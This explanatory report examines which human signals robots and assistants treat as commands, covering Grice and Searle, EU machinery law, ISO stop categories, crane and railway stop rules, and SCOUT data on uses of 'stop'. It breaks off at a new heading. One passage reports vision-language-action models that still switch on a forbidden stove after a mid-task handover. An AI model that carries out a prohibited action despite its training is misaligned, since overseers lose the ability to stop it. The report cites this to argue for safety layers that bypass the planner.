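# Which human signals count as commands for robots and assistants

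## What makes a signal a command

People control robots and digital assistants mostly through words, buttons and screens. But a person near a robot also points, nods, looks away, flinches, sighs and sometimes cries out, and a machine with a camera and a microphone can detect much of this. Designers must decide which human signals the machine should obey, which it should use only to interpret what someone said, and which it should ignore. Machinery law and safety standards cover some signals, mainly those from stop buttons and protective sensors. The hardest cases, which these rules don't cover, are those in which a person's behaviour contradicts an instruction they have just given.

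A user asks a care robot, "help me stand up", and the robot begins to lift. Halfway up, the user gasps, looks away, raises a palm towards the robot and says "keep going" in a strained voice. At face value, the words are a request to continue, but the palm is a request to stop. The gasp could come from pain, effort or a cold gripper on a bare arm, and the averted gaze could have almost any cause. Deciding how the robot should respond is easier once we know which of these four signals are commands.

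### Meaning something by a signal

In *Meaning*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1957) distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning. Nobody means anything by them, and it is a contradiction to say that they meant measles but the patient didn't have it. Three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full, have non-natural meaning. The conductor meant something by ringing, so one can add without contradiction that the conductor was mistaken. When a gasp means pain, its meaning is natural.

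On Grice's account, a person non-naturally means something by an act if the person intends it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. One of his examples is a policeman who wants to stop a car. A wave means "stop" because the driver brakes on seeing what the policeman wants, whereas standing in the road does not, since the driver would brake as he would for a fallen tree.

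The philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* defines directives as speech acts in which a speaker tries to get a hearer to do something. They range from modest invitations to fierce insistence. A general who asks a private to clean the room is very likely giving an order, while a private who asks a general to do so is not, but both requests are directives because they have the same purpose. Similarly, "could you go a bit slower?" and "slow down" are both directives when said to a robot.

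A command is a signal that a person gives to make a machine do something or stop doing it, intending the signal to be understood that way. It need not be verbal. In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin held that people can order and warn without speaking if the means are conventional, though he admitted that it is hard to say where convention starts. For example, someone who swings a stick at you has warned you, even if there is no agreed code.

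Whether a signal counts as a command should depend on what the person intends, even if the machine misses it. If a user raises a palm to stop a robot and its camera doesn't catch the gesture, the robot has failed to follow a command, and the user will see it that way. Austin, by contrast, thought that an order also needs "uptake", meaning that the hearer has to hear it and take it as an order. By that standard, the user would not have commanded the robot to stop, and no signal that a machine failed to perceive would be a command.

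Stop buttons are a problem for Grice's account of meaning. He required that the audience's recognition of the intention be a reason for the response and not merely its cause, but a stop button works only as a cause. A book falling on it would stop the motor as well as a finger would. A press is still a clear command, because makers and users share the convention that pressing it means stop. Grice saw a similar problem with traffic lights. He wanted to say that the red light meant that traffic was to stop, but he found it unnatural to name a person who meant it, so he settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

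Explicit instructions are commands given in words or through a control that exists for the purpose. An implicit signal, which may or may not be a command, is a gesture, glance, tone or bodily reaction from which the machine has to infer a wish. Researchers in human-robot interaction often draw this line elsewhere. *Invisible Strings* (Lewis, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum, with language, pointing and directed gaze as explicit because people intend them to communicate, and body language and breath as implicit because people mostly produce them without thinking. A raised palm is explicit by that definition, but this report groups it with the implicit signals because a robot has to work out what the palm is for, which it does not have to do with a stop button.

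### Cues

Most human signals that are not commands are cues. The term comes from biology. Laidre and Johnstone, in *Animal signals*, give the example of a mouse rustling in the undergrowth. A predator can use the noise to find the mouse, but the noise is a by-product of foraging. By contrast, a hermit crab raises its claw at a rival in a display that evolved to convey a readiness to attack, and on average both crabs gain when the rival backs off. Cartmill draws the same contrast between a pigeon that limps because it has hurt its leg and the broken-wing display that some birds use to lead predators away.

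If we define cues by a person's intention instead of natural selection, a cue is behaviour that tells an observer something although the person did not produce it to communicate. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, treats blushing as a signal in the biological sense, a bodily reaction that acquired a communicative function. But nobody blushes in order to be understood, so for a robot a blush is a cue. Smit also distinguishes signals and cues from coercion, such as a push that simply moves the other animal. A user who shoves the robot's arm aside may only be moving it. Grice, however, thought that a little push towards the door could carry meaning if the pusher wanted the other person to understand its purpose.

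The same behaviour can be both a signal and a cue. *Motion*, a paper on movement in animal communication, gives the example of the male manakin, a bird whose conspicuous courtship display is a signal to females and a cue to any predator within sight. *The Indexical Voice*, on what human and primate voices reveal, calls the two kinds of information "given" and "given off". A user who says "keep going" in a strained voice gives the words and gives off the strain at the same time.

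### Flinches, sighs and shouts

A flinch is clearly a cue rather than a command, even when it is informative. The user jerks back as a robot's arm comes near without deciding to, and so doesn't mean anything by it.

Suppose a robot is slow to bring a glass of water and the user lets out a long, theatrical sigh. Grice discussed two similar cases. In the first, a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. Grice denied that the child has told her anything. In the second, someone frowns deliberately, and onlookers who can see that the frown is deliberate will believe the person is displeased only if they take the frown as meant to convey displeasure. The theatrical sigh resembles the frown, so it is communication rather than a cue. It communicates that the user is fed up. The user also hopes that this will make the robot hurry, but Grice did not count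 such further effects as part of what a person means. The sigh is therefore a hint, and it becomes a command only if the user and the robot have an understanding that sighing means "faster".

To a robot's camera, a hand on its way to scratch a forehead can briefly look exactly like a raised palm. It is not a command, because the person does not intend to communicate anything to the robot. Grice observes that people presume someone means what an act normally conveys unless they have good reason to conclude otherwise. He notes that they also consider context. For example, a man who has just put a cigarette in his mouth is probably not reaching into his pocket for his keys. A robot could provisionally interpret the palm as "stop" and drop that interpretation once the hand reaches the forehead.

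When a user yells "stop!" at a grandson who is climbing on the table, the shout is a command to the grandson, not to the robot. For the robot, it is a cue that something alarming is happening in the room.

After the user in the chair asks for help to stand, "keep going" is certainly a command by these tests, because it is an explicit instruction. The palm is probably a command to stop, although a hand reaching for balance looks much the same. The gasp, the averted gaze and the strained voice are cues.

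### Acting on what is not a command

A robot can treat an implicit signal in three ways. It can let the signal override the explicit instruction, and stop lifting even though the user said "keep going". It can use the signal to help interpret the instruction. For example, "keep going" doesn't specify a speed, so a strained voice is a reason to go slowly. Or it can ignore the signal, as it probably should if the user merely glances at the window.

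Whether a signal is a command and whether the robot should act on it are separate questions, so a cue that isn't a command can still override what the robot is doing. Industrial safety engineering treats the two questions separately. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell for a walking robot with an emergency stop button and a light curtain, a set of light beams across the open side of the cell. The system issues the same demand for a stop when someone presses the button, which is a command, and when someone wanders through the beams, which is not. Like Grice's policeman standing in the road, the person in the beams causes a stop by being in the way, but unlike the policeman, they don't intend to.

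A gasp can justify stopping without being a command to stop. Searle's account also shows how a gasp could count against clear words. Searle observed that a person who gives an order expresses a wish for the thing to happen, even if the person does not have that wish. A user may say "keep going" out of pride, without wanting to continue, and a gasp could be evidence of that.

A robot may stop for the gasp whether or not it is a command, but whether it is one affects what the robot should do next. Searle borrowed an illustration from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective corrects his list. The shopper can't fix the mistake by changing his own list, because it says what he was supposed to buy. What a robot infers from a gasp is like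 the detective's list, a record of the person's state. If the robot learns that the cold gripper caused the gasp, it should correct the record, and it no longer has a reason to stop. A command to stop is like the shopper's list. The robot should not cancel it because the user had a poor reason for giving it, and it stands until a person withdraws it.

A signal can be a clear command even if the robot has grounds to refuse it, for instance when obeying would injure someone.

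### How a signal reaches the motors

A robot that works near people typically has two routes from signal to motor. One runs through a safety controller, a simple industrial computer that monitors itself for faults. Ding and colleagues divide this route into detection (the button and the light curtain), evaluation (the controller) and reaction (the halt). Because each part does so little, engineers can calculate how often it will fail dangerously. In a Siemens emergency-stop system that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the evaluation part has about five dangerous failures per billion hours, which meets the highest grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. That system reacts by cutting the power. A walking robot would fall over if its power were cut, so theirs has to halt while keeping its balance, and they cannot certify this kind of halt. A robot holding a person who is halfway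 through standing up presents a similar difficulty.

The inputs to such a controller are also simple, such as whether a beam is broken or a button is pressed. Ding and colleagues gave their robot a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles, but they left the sensor out of the certified argument because they had not established that it was reliable or independent of the rest of the system. Software that listens for gasps would probably be even harder to certify.

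Everything that needs interpretation goes to the planner, the software that works out what the robot should do next. In newer robots the planner is often a vision-language-action model. *VLSA* (2025) describes the usual layout, in which one encoder converts camera images into numerical form, another does the same for language, a further stage combines the two, and a decoder turns the result into movements. The models that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* take in camera images, the robot's own position and a language instruction, and output short sequences of arm movements with a gripper setting. A model of this design could in principle pick up a raised palm, but it can't pick up the gasp or the strain in "keep going" unless designers add an input for sound.

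Liu and colleagues also found a weakness that bears on stopping. They took models trained to suppress a particular task, let the original model begin that task, and then handed control to the trained model partway through. Some models that left a stove off when they started from scratch switched it on in nearly every trial after an early handover, and in every trial after a later one. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. The team's own method, which trains the model to hold still at every stage of the forbidden task, cut completion after handover from 99.7 per cent to 1.3 per cent, with no recorded drops. The tasks were simulated and holding still was a suitable response to them, and the prohibition came from training, not from a person calling out midway. Even so, the stove result is a strong reason to keep a route to the motors that bypasses the planner.

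*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that models of this type in factory robots have to operate under certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops. An extra software check on the model's output does not replace them. The check in *VLSA* replaces unsafe movements with safe ones and passes the rest through unchanged, but it guards against collisions, so it would not end a collision-free lift that the user wants to stop.

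### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A planner that infers wishes can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to detect a real wish, as when the user wants to stop but the robot keeps lifting them out of a chair. A false alarm is the detection of a wish that isn't there, as when the robot halts because somebody cleared their throat. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A robot that stops at every sharp breath will seldom miss a real wish to stop, but it will interrupt many lifts that users wanted to continue.

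How many false alarms there are depends on the base rate, which is how common the wish is. If people often gasp when they stand up and seldom want to stop, most of the stops that a gasp triggers will be false alarms, even if the software never mistakes another sound for a gasp.

The harm done by each kind of error also matters. Laidre and Johnstone describe mantis shrimps that threaten their rivals even while moulting, when they are unable to follow through. The rivals flee anyway, because few of the animals are moulting at any one time and challenging a real threat can be extremely dangerous. Ignoring a gasp can also be a serious error, since the robot may be lifting a person in pain, but harmless gasps may well be common. Laidre and Johnstone also report that vervet monkeys stop responding to individuals whose alarm calls have proved unreliable. Users could respond similarly to a robot's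 needless stops, by talking over them or switching the function off.

The robot can also ask the person what they want, but someone partway between sitting and standing is unlikely to welcome many questions. According to *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), explicit confirmation can increase trust and task success, but it can also annoy people, and it wastes effort when the robot has already understood correctly.

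## Why stopping and starting follow different rules

European machinery law allows a machine to ask for confirmation before it starts something, but hardly ever before it stops. The main text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the older Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III contains the health and safety requirements that makers must meet before selling a machine in the EU. Most of the provisions on control concern buttons, levers and guards, but the reasons behind them are also relevant to human signals such as gasps and raised palms.

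It is not entirely clear whether the Regulation covers a care robot in a private home. The Regulation protects consumers as well as professional users, and its definition of a lifting operation includes lifting people. But it exempts household appliances that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a maker could try to argue that a care robot is such an appliance.

### Starting and stopping in Annex III

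A machine may start only when someone voluntarily operates a control provided for the purpose. The same applies to restarting it after a stoppage, whatever the cause, and to significantly changing how it is working. If a control can set off something hazardous, the maker has to design or protect it so that only a deliberate action can trigger it. For example, a press must not start because someone accidentally leans an elbow on a button. By the same reasoning, a television character who says "help me stand up" must not start a lift.

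As exceptions, someone may restart a machine with a different control, and a machine in automatic mode may start or restart without anyone's intervention, but only if this creates no hazardous situation. A care robot that stopped because a person gasped, and then determined that its cold gripper had caused the gasp, could arguably resume by itself under the automatic-mode exception. If the robot were supporting the person's weight on its arms, though, it would be safer to wait for a "yes".

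The requirements are much more permissive about who can stop a machine and when. Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and this control has priority over the start controls. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. If there are several control positions, using one must disable everything except the stop controls at the others, so that two operators cannot drive the machine at once. Similarly, the selected operating mode overrides all other modes but not the emergency stop.

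The difference is clearest when a technician has to run a machine with a guard removed. Hazardous parts may then move only while the technician keeps operating a control. Nobody must be able to start them through the machine's sensors, on purpose or by accident, so a wave at a camera could not set them moving. Sensors and guards may stop machines without these restrictions, however, and an interlocked guard must stop the hazardous parts whenever someone opens it.

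Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a set time. The validation signal is in effect a repeated "carry on", so a dead battery in the driver's handset will stop the machine. This rule would work poorly for speech, because someone being helped out of a chair by a robot would have to keep repeating "keep going".

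One provision of the Regulation, which lets a person supervising an autonomous mobile machine remotely start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, does not fit the pattern. Read literally, it allows these actions, even stopping, only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area and the protective devices are operational. The drafters may have been thinking of machines that are dangerous to halt in the wrong place, or they may not have considered stops separately.

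### The requirement that mentions gestures

Annex III mentions gestures and facial expressions once, in requirement 1.1.6(g). The requirement covers machines that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy and have "self-evolving" behaviour or logic, which roughly means that they learn. Where relevant, makers must adapt such a machine to respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example "verbally through words and non-verbally through gestures, facial expressions or body movement". The machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why.

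If these words list human signals the machine must react to, a robot that ignored a raised palm might breach the requirement. If they list ways the machine can reply, the robot only needs a suitable way to answer people.

Grammatically, the requirement seems to be about the machine's replies, because "verbally" and "non-verbally" describe how the machine responds, and the rest of the sentence is also about what the machine communicates. The requirement also belongs to a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, whereas the rules on stopping are elsewhere. On the other hand, few machines have a face, so it would be odd to expect facial expressions from them. A machine also can't respond appropriately to people unless it detects something of what they do. Even if the requirement implies some perception, it doesn't make any particular gesture a command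 or settle what should happen when a gesture contradicts someone's words.

Another requirement gives makers a better legal reason to account for a raised palm. They must ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations. Makers can easily foresee that a frightened user will put up a hand instead of reaching for the stop button.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

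Technical standards specify much of what the law leaves open. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. In September 2026 the EU recognised it under the old Machinery Directive, so makers who follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. The part on the robots themselves (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for three stopping functions.

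A person deliberately triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated device to avert danger, and it ends all of the machine's hazardous functions. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for instance when a sensor detects someone too close, and it ends the hazardous functions that the safeguard is meant to control. A normal stop is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, a normal stop should be safe too, for instance by not releasing a load unintentionally. The committee hoped that a proper normal stop would discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

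Each safety function has a performance level (PL), a grade from a to e for how rarely it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when someone needed it. PL c corresponds to 1–3 dangerous failures per million hours, and PL d to 0.1–1. A fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock would have roughly 9–26 dangerous failures a year at PL c, and 1–9 at PL d.

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for all safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that the new edition lowers the default for the emergency stop to PL c but keeps it at PL d for the protective stop and the enabling function (explained below). Designers can depart from these defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

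The stop a person asks for can fail more often than the stop a sensor triggers, probably because the Regulation requires an emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them. A light curtain has to work every time somebody walks towards the robot, even if that person doesn't know they are in danger. An emergency stop matters when the other safeguards have failed or don't cover the situation, and even then someone has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it.

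The lower default is therefore no evidence that commands matter less than cues, but it does suggest that the maker of a care robot should not rely on users to call out when a lift hurts them. Limits on force and speed should protect users first, with their commands as additional protection. ISO 10218 contains limits on the pressure and force of contact for robots that share a space with workers, but these are meant for industry, and a frail person might need lower ones.

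### A switch that treats a flinch as a stop

An enabling device is a hand-held switch that permits motion only while someone holds it in its middle position. Workers use it when they have to program or adjust a robot from inside its guards. A light squeeze puts the switch in the middle position, but the worker still has to start the movement with another control. The robot stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard enough to push the switch past the middle. After a hard squeeze, the worker has to release the switch completely before it will permit motion again. Otherwise the robot could start up again as the worker's grip relaxed.

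A simpler two-position switch would stop the robot if the worker fainted or ran away, but would keep it running if the worker panicked and clenched a fist. A three-position switch stops the robot in all these cases. ISO 10218 classes this as a protective stop, the kind a sensor would trigger, even though a person is holding the device.

Some robots can move only while a worker holds a switch within a narrow range of pressure. If the worker tells the robot to move and then clenches the hand in fright, the clench is only a cue, but it overrides the instruction and the robot stops. No software has to work out why the hand tightened, because the worker is already holding the switch and only pressure within that range counts as permission to move. A camera would have a much harder task, because it would have to distinguish a flinch from every other movement people make.

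A care robot's user could hold such a switch during a lift. If the gasp came with a sudden clench of the switch, the lift would stop. But people who need help to stand often need both hands for support, and some can't control their grip precisely. Stopping partway through a lift also may not be safe.

### Whether a voice or a gesture can be an emergency stop

The Regulation requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. The device's controls must be clearly identifiable and visible, and quick to reach. Engaging the device must always trigger a stop, which must last until someone specifically releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The device must work at all times, in every operating mode.

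A microphone and some software could meet part of this. After someone said the stop word, the software could keep the robot stopped until someone gave a new instruction. But a spoken word is not a visible control, and a visitor new to the robot would not know which word to use. Noise can drown out the word, and the robot would also have to determine whether a spoken "stop" was meant for it. A raised palm has similar problems, because it only works when the camera can see it. The rule on engagement exists to prevent cases like an unheard "stop", where the user has done everything the device requires but has not triggered a stop.

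So a voice or gesture control most likely cannot serve as the emergency stop device that the Regulation requires. A maker can still add such a control, as long as the robot also has a conventional emergency stop device. If the robot accepts "stop" or a raised palm as a stop command, the rule that nothing may prevent a commanded stop presumably applies to that command too.

The rule about releasing the device is worth copying for gestures. When the user in the chair lowers the raised palm, the lift should stay stopped until the user says or does something that means "continue".

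### Crane operators and train drivers

Rules that let almost anyone stop a machine are much older than robots. On US construction sites, a crane operator who can't see the load depends on a signal person. *Signals—general requirements* (2012), a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), allows only one person at a time to give signals to a crane. But anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem must give a stop signal to the operator or the signal person. Under the neighbouring section 1926.1417(y), the operator must obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it".

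Other authorities have similar rules. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices* tells crane operators to respond only to the appointed signal person, but to obey a stop signal from anyone. Justice Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) is narrower, requiring operators of motorised materials-handling equipment to obey an emergency stop signal from any person whom the employer has allowed into the workplace. A trespasser's signal would not bind the operator, although ignoring it would be reckless.

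The crane rules place few limits on who may stop the crane, but they do prescribe the signal. In OSHA's *Standard Hand Signals*, "stop" is one arm held out sideways, palm down, and swung back and forth, and "emergency stop" is the same with both arms. A robot that recognised only these signals would not stop for a raised palm, though a sensible operator would.

Railways go further. In Transport Canada's *Signals*, part of the country's railway operating rules, the regular stop signal is a hand, flag or lantern swung from side to side across the track, but "any object waved violently by anyone on or near the track" also means stop. The rule dates back to at least 1911, when it appeared in a Grand Trunk Railway rule book reproduced by DCNRHS (2021), a railway history society. A person who has found a broken rail may have only a coat to wave and no knowledge of railway signals. The rule also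 means that the driver doesn't have to guess what the person intends. The railway accepts that trains will sometimes stop unnecessarily, for example when someone is flapping a coat at a wasp.

The Canadian rules also treat several kinds of uncertainty as a reason to stop. The crew must treat a hand signal as a stop signal if its meaning or intended recipient is in doubt, or if the crew member giving it disappears from view. A fixed signal that is missing or improperly displayed generally counts as the most restrictive indication it could give. Similarly, under the crane rules, an operator who loses contact with the signal person must safely stop, and may continue only after contact is restored and the operator has received and understood a proper signal.

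Permission to move again is much more restricted. When a flagman has stopped a train, it must not proceed until the flagman says so. Workers repairing railway equipment put up a blue flag, and only workers of the same class may take it down.

These rules are good evidence that the asymmetry works in practice, but they were written for human operators. The rule that violent waving means stop depends on a train driver's ability to tell a person waving a coat in alarm from a child waving hello, which drivers can usually do. A robot would need comparable perception. The rules also cover only signals, and do not require a crane operator to stop because a bystander looks worried.

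### The argument for the asymmetry

The crane rules, the railway rules and the Regulation all seem to rest on an argument like this one:

1. A machine that has stopped is usually less dangerous than one that is moving.
2. People can undo a needless stop by starting the machine again, but they can't undo a serious injury.
3. The person who notices a danger is often not the person in charge of the machine.
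4. There is often no time to find out who is signalling or whether they mean it.
5. Therefore, a machine should accept a stop from more people, in more forms and on weaker evidence than it requires for a start.

It is hard to dispute that anyone may be the first to notice a danger and that there is little time to act. This explains why the crane operator obeys a passer-by. The same applies in a home, where a visiting daughter may see that her father's foot is caught before he or the robot notices.

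A needless stop can't always be fully undone. Restarting a crane takes a few minutes, but a person whose care robot keeps halting may not reach the toilet in time or may be late for an appointment. A rule that lets anyone stop a machine also gives strangers some power over its user, which matters more for a robot that someone depends on than for a crane on a fenced site. These problems are a reason to make needless stops rarer and shorter, but not usually to make stopping as difficult as starting.

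The argument supports a low threshold only for signals to stop. A police officer who waves a robotaxi forward is asking it to move, so the crane rule can't justify obeying the gesture.

The weakest premise is that a stopped machine is less dangerous than a moving one. This is true of a press, a saw, a robot arm in an empty cell, or a crane whose load can hang from the hook for a while, but not of some of the robots people most want to apply it to.

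### When standing still is dangerous

A walking robot falls over without power, so an emergency stop that cuts power immediately may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Engineers therefore distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has come to rest.

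The American company Agility Robotics chose category 1 for an earlier version of its humanoid robot Digit. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the robot has a safety controller at PL d. A category 1 stop depends on the robot's balance control working for a few more seconds, which is a problem if the robot is being stopped because that control is faulty.

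A robot that is holding a half-standing person may drop them if it cuts power. If it freezes, it leaves them in a tiring crouch that weak legs may not be able to sustain. The best response probably depends on how far the lift has gone. When the user has barely left the seat, the robot can lower them again. When they are nearly upright, steadying them on their feet may be safer than reversing the movement. In between, the robot could hold still for a moment and then usually lower them.

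If a robot has pinned someone's hand against a table and stops exactly where it is, the pressure may stay on and prolong the injury, so the robot has to open its gripper or back off slightly. IBF Solutions explains that ISO 10218 distinguishes this kind of contact, in which the robot clamps a body part, from contact in which it merely pushes the person, who can then move away. For cases where the power is already off, the standard's table of contents lists a clause on movement without drive power, and the Regulation requires makers to include instructions for rescuing people immediately and gently.

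The European Union's Regulation allows for such cases in several places. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must trigger certain "safeguard movements" or let someone trigger them. Nothing the machine holds may fall. The Regulation also recognises an operational stop, which leaves the power on while the machine monitors that it stays at rest. A machine does not need an emergency stop device if the device would not lessen the risk. The section on normal, operational and emergency stops does not cover the travelling function of mobile machinery, which has its own braking requirements.

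So it is better to treat "stop" as an instruction to go to a safe state, which does not always mean standing still. The argument for treating stopping and starting differently still mostly holds. Anyone may interrupt the machine without knowing what the safe state is. The visiting daughter can shout "stop!" without deciding whether the robot should hold her father, lower him or let go of his foot.

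A stop has some of the risks of a start if reaching the safe state requires movement. Suppose a robot helping someone stand responds to every gasp by lowering them back into the chair. If the user gasped from effort and was about to take their own weight, the unexpected descent could make them fall. Low standards of evidence are easiest to defend for responses that do little harm when mistaken, such as slowing down or holding still for a second, so reversing a lift should require better evidence.

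For the care robot, this suggests pausing the lift briefly when the user raises a palm, even though they are saying "keep going". A longer freeze or an immediate descent would be harder to justify from the palm alone. If the user presses a stop button, the robot only has to work out how to end the lift safely, not whether the user wants it to end.

### Standards for robots that need power to stay upright

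Existing standards leave a gap for humanoid robots, and BSI, the British standards body, has published the case for closing it. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots that move around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 humanoid safety studies and found that research has been slow to take up key safety standards. Most of the studies focused on physical safety, and fewer dealt with standardisation.

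A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the industrial part of the gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text. It covers industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication would be due around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists the project as *prEN ISO 25785-1*, so it should also become a European standard.

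Even when it is finished, the standard won't cover care robots in homes. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. A second part, on how companies should integrate these robots into particular applications, is still to come.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which describes legged humanoids as less predictable than comparable wheeled robots and a bigger safety risk near people. When Digit 5 detects someone nearby, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You*, describes a promotional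 video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer explained that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

The person's presence is only a cue, and the robot kneels to reach a safe state, presumably because a robot that is already low can't fall far. This is a sensible way to handle balance in a warehouse, but it would not help a robot with a person in its arms, because the robot would take the person down with it.

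China is planning its own standards for humanoid robots, some of them mandatory. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft guideline that sets a 2028 target for those standards and includes safety and ethics. In December 2026 the industry ministry sought public comment on plans for nine compulsory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the ethics standard would require a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

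This rule, like the Regulation's requirement of voluntary actuation, is about starting. If it covered helping someone out of a chair, the words "help me stand up" would probably be enough confirmation. The standard would still have to specify what a user must do to withdraw that confirmation, and whether a gasp could be enough.

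## Spoken words and tone of voice

"Stop" is the simplest spoken command, but people use the word in several ways, and a robot that halts correctly can still do the wrong thing next. Some of the best evidence on how people say it to robots comes from *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 278 recorded dialogues in which 93 people directed a small wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building to count doorways, shovels and other objects. The participants sat elsewhere and saw only a map that filled in as the robot moved, photographs they requested, and the robot's text replies. They could phrase their instructions however they liked. In most sessions a hidden experimenter interpreted what they said, and in every session another experimenter drove the robot with a joystick.

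### Four meanings of "stop"

In *Making Sense of Stop*, Bonial, Hudson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 208 of these sessions and classified 132 uses of "stop", recording when the person said it and whether it seemed to correct an earlier instruction. They call the counts rough because they had to judge each speaker's purpose from the surrounding dialogue.

| When the person said "stop" | No sign of a correction | Sign of a correction |
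|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 38 | 0 |
| While settling what the instruction meant | 2 | 7 |
| While the robot was carrying it out | 59 | 12 |
| After the robot had finished | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 113 | 19 |

Only 71 of the 132 uses interrupted anything. The 38 in the first row mostly told the robot where to end up or separated one step from the next, as in "Move forward and stop in front of orange object". Seven of the 19 apparent corrections were answers to questions, such as "until I tell you to stop" when the robot asked how far to go. In the other 12, someone stopped the robot and then seemed to correct an instruction.

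The true number of corrections may be higher. Bonial and colleagues counted a correction if the next instruction reused part of the old one, or if there was other evidence of trouble, such as the robot failing to complete the movement. Otherwise they assumed that the speaker had moved on. If a speaker noticed a mistake and gave a completely different instruction, that correction could easily have been missed.

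In the lecture *Multifloor Dialogue Structure*, which draws on the same research, Traum (2022) lists four meanings of "stop": halt the motion, pause, cancel the current action, and cancel a future action. They differ mainly in what the robot should do afterwards.

If "stop" means "halt here", the robot should stay where it is and wait. A person guiding a robot along a corridor might say this at the right door. If "stop" means "pause", the robot has to remember the task and be ready to continue. For example, a person being helped to stand up by a care robot may want to catch their breath halfway and then continue getting up.

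If "stop" means "abandon the task", the robot should drop the rest of its plan. One SCOUT participant told the robot to turn in a full circle and take a photograph every 45 degrees. Partway round, the participant said "stop" and sent it towards a red bucket seen in one of the photographs. A robot that went to the bucket and then returned to finish the circle would have misunderstood. A user who says "stop, I'll stay in the chair" has also abandoned the task, and the robot should not try again when they next lean forward.

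"Stop" can also mean "never do this again", as in "stop interrupting me". The robot then needs to follow a lasting rule, though it may have nothing to halt at that moment. If a user being lifted says "stop grabbing my wrist", the robot should let go of the wrist and hold them differently in every later lift, but the user may still want help getting up.

Halting first suits nearly all of these meanings, because the robot can halt before it knows which one the speaker intended, and the speaker's next sentence will often make that clear. Bonial and colleagues recommend that a robot interrupted in this way compare the new instruction with the old one and combine them if they belong together. In one dialogue, a participant told the robot to go straight for five feet, stopped it, and then said "go east, go east five feet", changing only the direction.

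If the person says nothing more, the robot should wait rather than resume, because in 59 of the 71 interruptions there was no sign that the speaker wanted a corrected version of the same task.

Halting first is sometimes the wrong response. A robot that reacts only to the sound of "stop" will also halt when the user says "don't stop". A complaint about a habit may not concern the robot's present movement. But a halt of about a second usually does little harm in these cases, provided that the robot can hold its position safely. If the robot is already standing still when it hears "move forward and stop at the wall", halting does no harm as long as it then follows the whole instruction.

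A robot also has to stop quickly when told to. In a dialogue that Traum reproduces, the participant says "robot stop" while the robot is heading to a doorway, and the experimenter who interprets the instructions relays the command to the driver about eight seconds later. The delay did no harm with a slow robot in an empty building, but a care robot could finish lifting someone in that time. It should therefore react to the word "stop" before its slower software has interpreted the whole sentence.

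The proportions in the table probably don't apply to care robots. The SCOUT participants were in another room, so the robot could not hurt or frighten them. Someone held in a care robot's arms would presumably say "stop" out of pain or fear more often, and would more often mean "abandon this".

### How a machine decides that speech is meant for it

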